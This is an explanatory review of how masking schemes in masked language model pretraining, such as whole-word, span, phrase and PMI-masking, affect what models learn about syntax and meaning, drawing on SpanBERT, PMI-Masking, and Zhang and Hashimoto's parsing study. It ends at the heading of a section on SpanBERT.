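# Does the masking scheme change what a masked language model learns about syntax and meaning?

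## What is a masking scheme, and what would count as learning something different?

A masked language model is a neural network that learns from ordinary text by filling in blanks. A training program hides pieces of a passage, the network predicts them from the text on both sides, and the program adjusts the network's weights to make the right answers more probable. The exercise resembles the cloze test, which Wilson Taylor proposed in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. Filling in blanks became a standard way to train language models after Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced *BERT* (2018). After this pre-training, a user can train the model further for a particular job, called a downstream task, such as finding the answer to a question in a passage.

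A masking scheme is the rule for choosing which pieces of text to hide. BERT's rule picks small pieces individually at random. Later schemes hide whole words, runs of neighbouring words, or phrases, and their designers have often argued that the choice affects what a model learns about language. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), for example, claimed in *ERNIE* that a model learns both syntactic and semantic information from having to restore whole phrases and names. Most of the controlled comparisons date from 2019 to 2023, but model builders still face the choice. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish model, weighs BERT's rule against whole-word masking and a scheme that follows the structure of Turkish words. It keeps BERT's rule based on word counts, without a training run to compare the three.

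### How the training works

A masked language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, usually keeping common words whole and dividing rarer ones into several tokens. *PMI-Masking* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "eigenvalue", which becomes four tokens, e-igen-val-ue.

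BERT's training program randomly chooses 15% of the token positions in each passage, a share called the masking rate. It replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a placeholder called the mask symbol and 10% with random tokens from the vocabulary, and it leaves the other 10% unchanged. In all three cases the model has to predict the original token. Devlin and colleagues give the example "my dog is hairy", where the program has chosen "hairy". The model's input is usually "my dog is [MASK]", but occasionally it is "my dog is apple" or the original sentence.

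Devlin and colleagues used this mixture because the mask symbol never appears in downstream tasks, so a model trained to predict only at placeholders would later meet a different kind of input. With the mixture, any ordinary-looking token may be a random replacement or one the model has to predict, and they argue that this forces the model to keep a useful representation of every token. The random replacements affect only 1.5% of all tokens, which they judged too few to do harm. Many later schemes inherited the mixture, but Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, found that models usually do worse with it than when every chosen token is replaced by the placeholder.

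At each chosen position the model gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The training penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true token. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. For a whole passage the penalties add up:

loss = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃), summed over the chosen positions i

Here xᵢ is the original token at position i, and x̃ is the passage after the program has altered it. The masking scheme affects this formula only through the choice of positions, which determines what remains visible in x̃. Any difference in what a model learns under two schemes must therefore come from that choice.

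### Five schemes on one sentence

The table shows one possible outcome of each scheme for the sentence "The editor in chief of the journals in Kuala Lumpur checks each eigenvalue", assuming the tokenizer splits only the last word. Black squares mark hidden tokens. The masking rate applies to the whole passage, which in BERT can be up to 512 tokens long, so a single sentence may have more or less than 15% of its tokens hidden.

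| Scheme | Unit that disappears together | One possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token masking | one token | The editor in ■ of the journals in Kuala ■ checks each e-■-val-ue. |
| Whole-word masking | all tokens of a word | The editor in chief of the journals in Kuala Lumpur checks each ■-■-■-■. |
| Span masking | a run of random length and position | The editor in chief of ■ ■ ■ ■ Lumpur checks each e-igen-val-ue. |
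| Phrase masking | a phrase or name that a language tool has found | The editor in chief of ■ ■ in Kuala Lumpur checks each e-igen-val-ue. |
| PMI-masking | words that keep company far more often than chance | The ■ ■ ■ of the journals in Kuala Lumpur checks each e-igen-val-ue. |

Single-token masking, BERT's original scheme, ignores word boundaries, so it often hides only part of a word, as in e-■-val-ue for "eigenvalue". If each token has a 15% chance of being selected and "igen" is selected, the other three pieces all go unselected about 61% of the time (0.85³). All four are selected only about once in 2,000 passages that contain the word (0.15⁴). The argument for masking larger units starts from the suspicion that a missing piece is too easy to predict when the rest of its word is visible.

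Google added whole-word masking to its BERT code in May 2019. The release notes give the example of the name Philammon, which the tokenizer splits into "phil", "am" and "mon". The old code could hide only the middle piece, while the new code hides all three or none, at the same overall masking rate. The two schemes treat single-token words the same way. Levine and colleagues counted an average of 1.08 tokens per word in English text with a vocabulary of BERT's size, so whole-word masking changes rather little there.

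"Span masking" is a looser term that covers several recipes. *SpanBERT* (Joshi, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measures spans in words. It draws each length from a geometric distribution, which favours short spans, caps it at 10 words, and starts the span at a random word. The mean length is 3.8 words. *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2023) measures spans in tokens, so a span can begin or end inside a word. It uses a steeper distribution and reports a mean of about 2 tokens. Wettig and colleagues use T5's recipe, with spans averaging 3 tokens. *POSPAN* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compares a fixed length of 4 tokens, a mixture of lengths from 1 to 4, and random lengths from two distributions. It then adds a control over the distance between spans, which earlier recipes left to chance. A result for one recipe may therefore not hold for another.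 Spans of 2 tokens, for example, are closer in length to BERT's single tokens than to SpanBERT's spans.

Phrase masking needs an outside source of phrase boundaries because raw text does not mark them. Sun and colleagues used language tools to find phrases and names, and trained their Chinese model in stages, first on single characters, then on phrases, then on names. Joshi and colleagues tested noun phrases and names as separate schemes in English. Each scheme drew half of its masks from the tool's output and half from ordinary whole words, so even the "noun phrase" model spent much of its training on other masks. *Linguistic Entity Masking to Improve Cross-Lingual Representation of Multilingual Language Models* (2025) describes a scheme that uses the linguistic unit only to choose where to mask, then hides a single token inside it.

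PMI-masking replaces the parser with counting. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur side by side with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w₁w₂) = log [ p(w₁w₂) / (p(w₁) · p(w₂)) ]

If two words each make up one in 10,000 words of a corpus, chance would put them next to each other once in 100 million places. If they occur together once in 100,000 places, that is 1,000 times as often as chance predicts, and their PMI is high. A naive extension of the formula to three words gives "Kuala Lumpur is" a high score simply because "Kuala Lumpur" is a strong unit. Levine and colleagues therefore try every way of cutting a sequence into parts and keep the lowest score. This moves "Kuala Lumpur is" from about position 43,000 among three-word sequences down to 1.6 million, and lifts "editor in chief" from 210,000 to 33,000. Their final list holds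 800,000 sequences of two to five words and covers about half of the tokens in the training text. The scheme uses whole-word masking for the rest.

All of these schemes have the model predict each hidden token separately. Suppose a scheme hides both words of "Kuala Lumpur". The loss is then −log p(Kuala | visible text) − log p(Lumpur | visible text), and the second term doesn't depend on what the model predicted for the first blank. If Kuala Lumpur and New York both fit the context, the model can split its probability between them in each blank, with no extra penalty for allowing "New Lumpur". *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the sentence "New York is a city". BERT predicts "New" and "York" separately, each from "is a city", whereas XLNet can also predict "York" from "New". According to Google's release notes, whole-word masking still predicts each token independently.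 SpanBERT adds a second training objective, which predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones at the two edges of the span, but it also works token by token. It is therefore imprecise to say that a model "predicts whole phrases". Masking a larger unit hides neighbouring tokens that would otherwise have helped with each prediction.

### Syntax, meaning and three senses of "learned"

A syntactic regularity is a pattern in the form and order of words. One is subject-verb agreement: the verb in the example sentence is "checks" and not "check" because its subject, "editor", is singular, even though the plural "journals" is closer to the verb. A semantic regularity is a pattern in what words mean or refer to, such as the fact that editors can check eigenvalues but not the reverse. This includes facts about named things, such as Sun and colleagues' example of Harry Potter and its author, J.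 K. Rowling. One blank often involves both kinds of regularity. To restore "checks", a model needs both the singular ending and a verb for something editors do to numbers. So there is no simple rule that masking one kind of unit teaches syntax and masking another teaches semantics.

Masking schemes can't be compared fairly by how well each model performs on its own training exercise, because the exercises differ in difficulty. Wettig and colleagues report this for the masking rate. They measured perplexity, which grows with the average loss per token, so lower is better. Their model reached a perplexity of 17.7 with 15% of tokens hidden and 69.4 with 40% hidden. After further training, however, the 40% model did better on all three downstream tasks in the comparison, for example by 89.8 to 88.0 on SQuAD, a test of question answering. Training loss was also misleading in *Tiny-Scale Chinese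 BERT Pretraining* (2026), which tested three models. The one that sometimes saw similar words in place of the mask symbol had the lowest training loss but was a much poorer language model when evaluated on whole sequences.

Researchers therefore look for other signs of learning, and they use the word "learned" in at least three senses.

One method measures preference. The tester shows the model a minimal pair, two slightly different sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "The editor of the journals checks" and "The editor of the journals check", and sees whether the model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. BLiMP, the usual test of this kind for English, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and a model with random weights scores 50%. This is the most direct of the three methods because the model receives no further training. The equivalent for facts is to blank out a name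 and see what the model predicts in its place.

Another measure is how well a probe can recover linguistic information from the model. The tester freezes the model, takes the internal vectors it produces for each token, and trains a small classifier on them to predict, say, a word's part of speech or which words in a sentence refer to the same person. A good score means that the vectors hold the information, but not that the model uses it to make predictions. Part of the score may also come from the classifier.

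The last is transfer, in which the tester trains the whole model further on a downstream task and checks whether it does better than a model pretrained with a different masking scheme. This is what most users care about, but the extra training makes it hard to separate what the model knew beforehand from what it learned during that training, as Samuel and colleagues point out.

The same models can differ in one of these senses but not in another. Samuel and colleagues trained models on 100 million words of British English, changing only the masking scheme, and applied all three tests. On four downstream tasks, whole-word masking averaged 88.4 and single-token masking 88.2, a difference within the spread between runs. The probes gave 95.3 for both. On BLiMP, the whole-word model scored 80.1 and the single-token model 83.4. Judged by BLiMP alone, whole-word masking would seem to teach less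 grammar, although the probes show no difference. Samuel and colleagues attribute the BLiMP gap to the scoring method, which can mask only part of a word, something a whole-word model never sees in training.

Measures of meaning can also conflict. In the Chinese experiment, whole-word masking cut perplexity by 39.5% relative to single-token masking. It also restored 11 of 50 missing facts, compared with 8 for single-token masking, though chance could easily produce a difference that small. But it did worse at semantic discrimination and slightly worse at judging grammar.

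## Why might the hidden unit matter, and why might it not?

The case for hiding larger units is that the visible pieces of a word often reveal a missing piece. Levine and colleagues use a sentence about approximating a matrix that contains "its largest e-■-val-ue". Only "igen" fits the gap, and a model can fill it from the neighbouring pieces without using the words about the matrix. If the model gives "igen" a probability of 0.99, the penalty is only about 0.01, so training on that gap barely changes the model. If the program hides all four pieces, the model has to use the rest of the sentence to work out that the missing word is "eigenvalue" and not, say, "entry".

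At a masking rate of 15%, single-token masking rarely stops a model from using a word's visible pieces to predict a hidden one. When it hides one piece of a four-piece word, it also hides the other three with probability 0.15³, or about 1 in 300, whereas whole-word masking always hides them. Suppose a corpus contains "eigenvalue" 10,000 times, split into four pieces each time. In one pass through the corpus, either scheme hides about 6,000 of the word's 40,000 tokens. Whole-word masking hides all four pieces in about 1,500 occurrences. Single-token masking spreads the hidden tokens over about 4,800 occurrences and hides all four pieces in only about 5 of them.

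Levine and colleagues conclude that BERT's scheme trains too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. One could reply that the model has other chances to connect the two ideas, such as when it can use a visible "eigenvalue" to predict a hidden "matrix". To measure the shortcut's effect, Levine and colleagues shrank the vocabulary from 30,000 entries to 2,000, which raised the average word from 1.08 tokens to 2.06, and trained models with single-token and whole-word masking. They scored the models on SQuAD 2.0, a version of the question-answering test in which some questions have no answer. The single-token model's score fell from 79.3 to 72.8, and the whole-word model's from 79.7 to 77.6. Some of the fall may come from 512 tokens covering a shorter stretch of text, but that handicap applies to both schemes, and the gap between them still grew from 0.4 points to 4.8. This evidence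 is indirect, since we can't tell from a question-answering score which associations a model has missed.

### Shortcuts between words

With BERT's usual vocabulary, few English words have more than one piece, so the argument would matter little if it applied only to words. Levine and colleagues extend it to collocations, the word groups that PMI-masking hides together. A model can complete "Kuala ■" as easily as "e-■-val-ue", and when single-token masking hides "Lumpur", it leaves "Kuala" visible 85% of the time. English has tens of thousands of words in frequent use but millions of collocations, which is too many to add to the vocabulary, and many are too rare for a model to learn as separate symbols. Hiding collocations as units leaves the vocabulary unchanged.

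The scheme needs a list of collocations, and raw frequency would give a poor one. "Book is" occurs 34,772 times in their corpus and "boolean algebra" only 849 times, but "boolean algebra" is plainly the tighter unit. PMI ranks "boolean algebra" around 16,000th among two-word sequences and "book is" around 760,000th. The naive extension to n words, which overrates "Kuala Lumpur is", compares the sequence with its separate words:

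naive PMI(w₁…wₙ) = log [ p(w₁…wₙ) / (p(w₁) · … · p(wₙ)) ]

Splitting the three-word version into two terms shows where the flaw comes from:

naive PMI(w₁w₂w₃) = PMI(w₁w₂) + log [ p(w₁w₂w₃) / (p(w₁w₂) · p(w₃)) ]

Suppose, with invented figures for "Kuala Lumpur is", that "Kuala" and "Lumpur" each make up one word in a million and always occur together, while "is" makes up one word in 100 and follows "Kuala Lumpur" one time in 50. The first term is then log 1,000,000, or 13.8, and the second is log 2, or 0.7. The sequence scores 14.5, almost all of it from "Kuala Lumpur", although "is" has hardly any connection with the city's name.

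Written out, the corrected score, which is the lowest over all cuts, is:

PMIₙ(w₁…wₙ) = min over σ of log [ p(w₁…wₙ) / ∏ p(s) ], with the product over the parts s of σ

Here σ is a division of the phrase into two or more contiguous parts. A pair has only one division, so the formula gives the ordinary PMI. Three words allow 3 divisions and five words allow 15. In the invented example, the division "Kuala Lumpur | is" gives the minimum, 0.7. No division of "editor in chief" gives such a low value, because "editor" predicts "in chief" and "editor in" predicts "chief". The new formula therefore moves "editor in chief" up the ranking and "Kuala Lumpur is" down.

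How tightly words must go together to count as a unit is partly a matter of judgement. To choose the length of their list, Levine and colleagues had annotators label 1,000 sequences as collocations or not, and the annotators agreed on 80% of a shared sample of 100. The method also covers only neighbouring words, so it misses pairs such as "either" and "or", where one word predicts the other from a distance.

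### The target that all schemes share

The argument on the other side asks what a model would learn if it had unlimited text and unlimited capacity. Take one set of hidden positions and one blank within it, and call the visible text v. Let p(x | v) be the true probability that token x belongs in the blank, and q(x | v) the probability the model gives it. Averaged over all passages that share this visible text, the penalty for the blank is

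− Σ p(x | v) · log q(x | v) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q), summed over all tokens x

H(p) is the entropy of the true probabilities, the average penalty that even a perfect predictor would have because the blank is uncertain. KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so the penalty is lowest when the model predicts the true conditional probabilities. If a blank is "checks" 75% of the time and "rejects" 25% of the time, a model that predicts exactly those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.56. The average penalty is 0.65 for a model that predicts 90% and 10%, and 0.69 for one that predicts 50% each.

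A masking scheme hides each set of positions S with some probability μ(S). The overall loss is the sum of the prediction penalties for every S, weighted by μ(S). Changing the scheme changes the weights, but a model that gives the true conditional probabilities for every S minimises each term, so it minimises the sum whatever the weights are. Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, show that training approximates the true conditional for any distribution over hidden positions. *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) gives the same result for masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks over several steps.

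Single-token masking can hide any set of positions. In a passage of n tokens, it hides a particular set of k positions and nothing else with probability 0.15ᵏ · 0.85ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is never zero. In a 20-token sentence, it hides a given run of three neighbours and nothing else about once in 4,700 passes, but over unlimited training this happens any number of times. So in the limit, a model trained with single-token masking learns everything that one trained with span masking learns. If a program hides exactly 15% of each passage instead of deciding token by token, it can't produce sets of other sizes, but the tokens it hides can still include any short run of neighbours.

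In one respect single-token masking has the more complete exercise. The probability of a whole phrase follows from the chain rule:

p(Kuala, Lumpur | v) = p(Kuala | v) · p(Lumpur | Kuala, v)

The first factor is a prediction with both words hidden, and the second is a prediction with only "Lumpur" hidden. Single-token masking trains the model on both. A scheme that always hides the two words together never trains it on the second, so the model has no direct way to learn that "Lumpur" must follow "Kuala" and not "New".

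Torroba Hennigen and Kim provide some evidence that BERT's one-blank predictions carry this knowledge. They hid pairs of tokens in 1,000 examples from each of two datasets, SNLI (short sentences for testing inference) and XSUM (news summaries). They then compared BERT's own predictions, which treat the two blanks as independent, with a joint distribution over both tokens. They chose the joint distribution whose conditionals came closest to what BERT predicts when only one of the two tokens is missing. For neighbouring tokens, using the joint distribution lowered the smaller BERT model's perplexity from 74.7 to 21.6 on SNLI and from 39.3 to 8.4 on XSUM. For tokens at random distances the improvement was smaller, from 19.0 to 12.7 on SNLI and from 6.1 to 5.3 on XSUM, as one would expect if the information missing from the independent predictions mostly concerns how neighbours combine.

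The same experiment suggests that BERT falls short of the ideal limit. The conditional probabilities of a real distribution are always consistent with a single joint distribution, but Torroba Hennigen and Kim found signs that BERT's predictions are not. We therefore can't determine what happens to an actual model from the theoretical result about unlimited training.

### Where differences can still arise

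In practice, the masking scheme can affect what a model learns through how often each set of tokens is hidden in finite training, whether some sets are never hidden, and whether the choice of what to hide depends on the text.

Frequency matters because training time and network capacity are limited, so what the model learns depends on which errors the loss weighs heavily. A sentence about a trip might mention either "Kuala Lumpur" or "New York". If the program hides only "Lumpur", the visible "Kuala" is enough to identify the answer, and the model learns nothing about which city suits the trip. It has to use the rest of the sentence only when both words are hidden. At a 15% masking rate, single-token masking hides both words in 2.25% of occurrences and PMI-masking in 15%, nearly seven times as often. Whole-word masking hides all of a four-piece word about 300 times as often as single-token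 masking does. A higher masking rate narrows the gap, and at 40% the ratio falls to about 16.

Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, prove a more general version of this point. They consider data with two clearly separated kinds of text, such as code and prose, and show that a model can have nearly the lowest possible loss without having learned how common each kind is. If the visible text always reveals which kind the passage is, the model hardly uses its estimate of the overall proportions, so getting them wrong barely raises the loss. They prove that this extra loss can shrink exponentially with the amount of visible text while the error in the proportions stays the same size.

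In their simulation, passages had 63 positions and the true proportion was 50%, but the model started from 40%. When the masks left 31 positions visible, halving the error would take about 1.1 billion training steps by their formula, and no run did it within 100,000. They then made 10% of the masks leave only one position visible, which doesn't change the best solution. The error halved after 776 steps of exact gradient descent and a median of 900 steps of the noisier gradient descent used in practice.

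A collocation poses the same problem on a small scale, since the visible half of "Kuala Lumpur" reveals the hidden half. But Cai and Shi don't study collocations. Their simulated model had one adjustable parameter, and their main results are for a loss that scores all the hidden tokens jointly, whereas masked language models score each one separately.

Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling*, offer a theoretical reason to hide related tokens together. Imagine a program that repeatedly blanks out part of a text and refills it according to the true probabilities. If it blanks one word at a time, "Kuala Lumpur" can hardly ever turn into "New York", because the word that remains keeps restoring its partner. If it blanks both, the change can happen in one step. Li and colleagues prove that the faster such a process moves through all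 the plausible texts, the tighter the limit they can place on the error of a model trained with the same masks:

Γ ≤ C · I⁻¹

Γ is the variance of the learned parameters, I⁻¹ is the lowest variance that any well-behaved method can achieve with a large sample, and C is a constant that is small when the process moves quickly. The formula only gives an upper bound on the error, so a scheme with a large C could still do well. Li and colleagues also prove that, with large samples, hiding one more token per passage never makes the estimates less precise. In a simulation with a simple model from physics, larger masks gave lower error for the same amount of data. Both theorems assume that the loss scores the hidden tokens jointly and that the model can represent the true distribution exactly. Li and colleagues note that predicting larger hidden sets would probably require a larger model.

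Some schemes leave out certain sets of blanks. Whole-word masking never produces a partly hidden word such as "e-■-val-ue", so the loss doesn't directly constrain what the model predicts there. Its prediction depends on how well it generalises from other blanks. PMI-masking never shows "Kuala" next to a blank that should be "Lumpur", because it hides either both words or neither.

Levine and colleagues tested how the hidden unit used in training affects predictions by hiding one token at a time in a 110,000-token sample of web text. The model trained with single-token masking had a perplexity of 2.96, the one trained with random spans 4.30, and the one trained with PMI-masking 21.85. Yet the PMI-masked model did best on the downstream tasks. A test that hides one token at a time therefore favours a model trained the same way, which fits Samuel and colleagues' explanation of their whole-word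 model's lower BLiMP score.

The position of the mask can itself carry information if the scheme chooses it by looking at the text. Li and colleagues show that the training target then changes. Let r(S | x) be the probability that the scheme hides the set S when the text is x. The best prediction for the hidden tokens becomes

p(hidden tokens | v, S) = p(x) · r(S | x) / Σ p(x′) · r(S | x′)

where x′ runs over every text that could result from filling the blanks. If the scheme is equally likely to hide these positions whatever they contain, r cancels out and the ordinary conditional probability remains. This is the case for single-token masking and for random spans measured in tokens. It is not the case for phrase masking, whole-word masking or PMI-masking.

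Suppose the text is "She checks ■ ■" and the missing words are a noun phrase such as "the proofs" 60% of the time and an adverbial such as "very carefully" 40% of the time. If the masking scheme is three times as likely to hide noun phrases as adverbials, the best prediction is an 82% chance of a noun phrase (1.8 / 2.2). If it hides only noun phrases, the best prediction is 100%. These predictions are correct for the training task, but they overstate how often noun phrases follow "She checks" in ordinary English.

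PMI-masking hides a collocation as a unit, so a model trained this way should give "Lumpur" a probability close to zero when it sees "in Kuala ■". If the missing word were "Lumpur", the program would have hidden "Kuala" too. The perplexity of 21.85 may reflect this, a lack of practice with lone blanks, or both. Either way, the model's predictions in a test with lone blanks can mislead about what it knows, because they may depend more on the masking rules used in training than on its grasp of the language.

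### Do the useful masks have to be special?

A model trained with single-token masking gives the most direct evidence on whether larger units are necessary. Zhang and Hashimoto (2021), in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, set out to explain why BERT's scheme works so well when most of the words it masks seem unrelated to any downstream task. One popular explanation was that predicting a few of the masked words happens to resemble the task. Predicting the missing word in "I ■ this movie" means choosing between words like "like" and "hate", which is close to judging the reviewer's opinion, while predicting "this" in "I like ■ movie" is not.

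They first tried an artificial case, adding the word "positive" or "negative" to the end of each film review in a standard dataset, SST-2, so that hiding the last word gave the model exactly the task it would later face. They pre-trained small networks with different mixtures of this ideal mask and random masks, then trained them further on reviews without the added word. The benefit of pre-training shrank quickly as the share of ideal masks fell. A network that saw the ideal mask 80% of the time did worse than one that saw it every time. At 20%, pre-training helped little, and with only random masks it was worse than no pre-training.

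The next test used real BERT models on three tasks: judging film reviews, detecting extremely partisan news articles, and sorting news articles by topic. Training BERT from scratch was too expensive, so Zhang and Hashimoto continued its masked training on text from each task under different rules. One version hid only words related to the task, such as opinion words in the film reviews. Another hid only words unrelated to the task. A third used BERT's random masking, and a fourth skipped this step. They then trained each version on the task, with 20 labelled examples for the reviews and for the news topics and 515 for the partisan articles. They averaged the results over 20 random trials, or 50 for the partisan articles, where the test set was small and the scores varied more.

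Hiding only task-related words worked best. Random masking and the version that never hid task-related words both improved on the original BERT, which had no extra training. Random masking's results were much closer to that version's than to the best results. Zhang and Hashimoto conclude that most of the benefit of random masking comes from ordinary blanks. The test covers a second round of training on a model that had already learned a great deal, so the balance could be different in training from scratch. The result for task-related words also shows that the choice of what to hide can matter when the aim is one particular task.

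### How predicting tokens can reveal syntax

Zhang and Hashimoto use graphical models to explain what the ordinary blanks contribute. A graphical model is a network in which each variable is a node, and an edge joins two variables if they remain related once all the others are known. In 2006, Meinshausen and Bühlmann showed how to recover the edges by predicting each variable from all the others and keeping the variables that help. Masked language modelling does something similar with tokens, using a neural network instead of linear equations.

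A shared topic makes many words in a text related, even when they have no grammatical connection, such as "matrix" and "theorem" in the same article. Zhang and Hashimoto represent the topic as a hidden variable Z that affects every token. In a simplified version with continuous, normally distributed variables, they prove that predicting one variable from the others is roughly the same as inferring Z from the others and then predicting the variable from Z. The rest of the prediction depends only on direct links between the variables, and they suggest these links could correspond to syntax.

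They then ask how to measure the direct link between tokens xᵢ and xⱼ. Ordinary mutual information would pick up the shared topic. Conditional mutual information, written I(xᵢ; xⱼ | rest), measures how much knowing one token helps to predict the other when the rest of the sentence is already visible. Their bound shows when this removes the effect of the topic:

I(xᵢ; xⱼ | rest) − I(xᵢ; xⱼ | Z, rest) ≤ 2 · H(Z | rest)

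H(Z | rest) is the uncertainty about the topic after reading the rest of the sentence. If the other words make the topic clear, it is close to zero, so the topic can add very little to the measured link between the two tokens.

A masked language model gives an estimate Î of this quantity:

Î = E [ log p_θ(xᵢ | xⱼ, rest) − log E′ p_θ(xᵢ | xⱼ′, rest) ]

Here p_θ is the model's probability, E averages over the tokens that could fill the two positions, and E′ averages over alternatives xⱼ′ for the second position alone. The first term is the prediction of xᵢ when the model can see xⱼ, and the second is the prediction when it has to allow for every token that might stand there. If xⱼ makes no difference, the two terms are equal and the estimate is zero. For "The editor checks", replacing "editor" with "editors" should lower the probability of "checks", so the estimate should be positive. Zhang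 and Hashimoto prove that the error is limited by the model's prediction error:

|Î − I| ≤ E over xⱼ of KL( p(xᵢ | xⱼ, rest) ‖ p_θ(xᵢ | xⱼ, rest) )

The right-hand side is the training loss minus the unavoidable entropy, so a model that gets better at filling in blanks also gives better estimates of the direct links. The bound applies to blanks where one token is hidden and everything else is visible. Single-token masking trains on such blanks for every token, while a scheme that always hides whole units does not. Zhang and Hashimoto also had to approximate the averages, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the alternative tokens. They sampled from BERT by replacing the two tokens in turn for 2,000 steps, which assumes that BERT's samples resemble real text closely enough.

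### The parsing test

If these direct links correspond to syntax, they should resemble the links a linguist would draw. A dependency parse joins each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject or object to its verb. Zhang and Hashimoto computed the conditional mutual information between every pair of words in a sentence, then joined the words into the tree whose links had the highest total. They compared these trees with the human annotations in the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal articles, and measured the percentage of links that matched, ignoring direction and type.

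The main test used 389 sentences of at most 10 words, and a further test used 200 sentences averaging 24.1 words. The table also includes Klein and Manning's 2004 parser, which learns from sentences without parse trees but uses part-of-speech labels.

| Method | Short sentences | Longer sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random tree | 28.5 | 9.1 |
| PMI from word counts | 33.9 | 28.1 |
| BERT, conditional PMI of the two actual words | 52.4 | 44.8 |
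| Linking each word to its neighbour | 54.1 | 47.7 |
| Klein and Manning's parser | 55.9 | 48.8 |
| BERT, conditional mutual information | 58.7 | 50.6 |

BERT, which had never seen an annotated tree, scored 58.74 on the short sentences, against 55.91 for the older parser and 54.13 for linking neighbouring words. The margins are modest, but more detailed results suggest that BERT didn't just learn to link neighbours. On 5,000 other sentences, it found 59% of the links between verbs and their direct objects, compared with 30% for the neighbour method. For words joined by "and" or "or", it found 43%, compared with 8%. It did worse than the neighbour method on relations that usually join adjacent words, such as possessives (72% against 98%). Some of its apparent mistakes are debatable. In one sentence it linked "or" to "either", a sensible statistical connection but not the one in the treebank.

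Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, a similar study done at the same time. They used the conditional PMI of the two words actually in the sentence, and compared several models on 1,700 Wall Street Journal sentences. Trees from the BERT models matched 46% to 48% of the annotated links, while linking each word to its neighbour matched 49%. Zhang and Hashimoto's result for that measure agrees, so BERT's lead in their study depends on averaging over other words that could have appeared.

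BERT's advantage also depends on which parser score is used. The 55.91 comes from a public reimplementation that Zhang and Hashimoto trained themselves. Hoover and colleagues cite a score of 63.7 for short sentences from Klein and Manning's original paper, which is higher than BERT's. Both studies found that BERT scored far above chance, which supports a connection between its predictions and syntax but doesn't show that it is a good parser.

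Zhang and Hashimoto tested only a BERT trained with single-token masking. Their study shows that some syntax can emerge without larger hidden units, but it can't show that larger units make no difference, because a model trained by masking whole words, spans or phrases might have scored higher or lower on the same test. They suggest that future work could design masking strategies to improve the learning of these dependencies.

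The study by Hoover and colleagues offers weak evidence that the training task matters. In the trees from the smaller BERT model, 72% of the links join adjacent words, compared with 49% in the human annotations. XLNet, which learns to predict the words of a sentence in many random orders, is less biased towards adjacent words. Its smaller version found 25% of the links between non-adjacent words, compared with 21% for the smaller BERT and 13% for the larger one. Hoover and colleagues suggest that predicting in random orders may force XLNet to use more distant words, whereas BERT can usually rely on the neighbours. That fits the shortcut argument, but XLNet also differs from BERT in its architecture and training text, and either could explain the result.

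## Do models trained with different schemes do better on later tasks?

Researchers can isolate the effect of masking by pre-training several models that differ only in their masking scheme and comparing them on the same downstream tasks. Joshi and colleagues did this in 2019 and Levine and colleagues in 2020, and their experiments are still the main evidence on this question.

### SpanBERT's comparison of five schemes

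Joshi and colleagues trained five copies of the large version of BERT on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. They hid about 15% of the tokens for every model and varied only the rule for choosing them. To save computing time, they scored the models after 1.2 million training steps, half as many as in their main runs. Each step updates the weights once, using a batch of 256 passages.

In three of the downstream tasks, SQuAD 2.0, NewsQA and TriviaQA, the model answers a question by marking a stretch of text in a passage. The score, F1, gives partial credit when the marked words overlap with the right answer. In the coreference task, the model groups the expressions in a document that refer to the same person or thing. In MNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI, which reuses SQuAD's material, it judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.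 MNLI and QNLI belong to GLUE, a collection of nine sentence-level tasks.

| Task | Single tokens | Whole words | Named entities | Noun phrases | Random spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 83.8 | 84.3 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| NewsQA | 72.0 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| TriviaQA | 76.3 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| Coreference | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.6 | 76.7 | 76.4 |
| MNLI | 86.7 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 87.0 |
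| QNLI | 92.5 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| GLUE average | 83.2 | 82.9 | 83.2 | 83.5 | 83.4 |

Masking larger units helps with question answering. The SQuAD 2.0 score rises from 83.8 with single tokens to 85.4 with random spans, and the TriviaQA score rises by 2.5 points. Other tasks benefit little or not at all. The GLUE average moves from 83.2 to 83.4, and the coreference score falls from 77.7 to 76.4. All four larger units did worse than single tokens on coreference, although Joshi and colleagues had expected it to be one of the tasks that benefited most.

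Masking noun phrases or named entities doesn't consistently beat masking random spans. Noun phrases trail random spans by 0.4 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 1.1 on TriviaQA, tie on NewsQA, and lead by 0.1 on the GLUE average. Named entities nearly match random spans on TriviaQA but have the lowest scores of all on coreference and MNLI. The comparison slightly disadvantages the linguistic units, because half of the masks in those two models were whole words, which probably gave them fewer long blanks than the random-span model. But it shows that a scheme can improve question answering without following phrase boundaries.

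It is hard to judge how much of this is chance, because Joshi and colleagues give one score per scheme and mention no repeated pre-training. That is understandable, since a full-length run took 15 days on 32 graphics processors. The agreement among the four larger units is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all four are compared with the same single-token model. If that model scored low on SQuAD 2.0 or high on coreference by chance, every larger unit would show the same apparent gain or loss.

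### What the rest of SpanBERT adds

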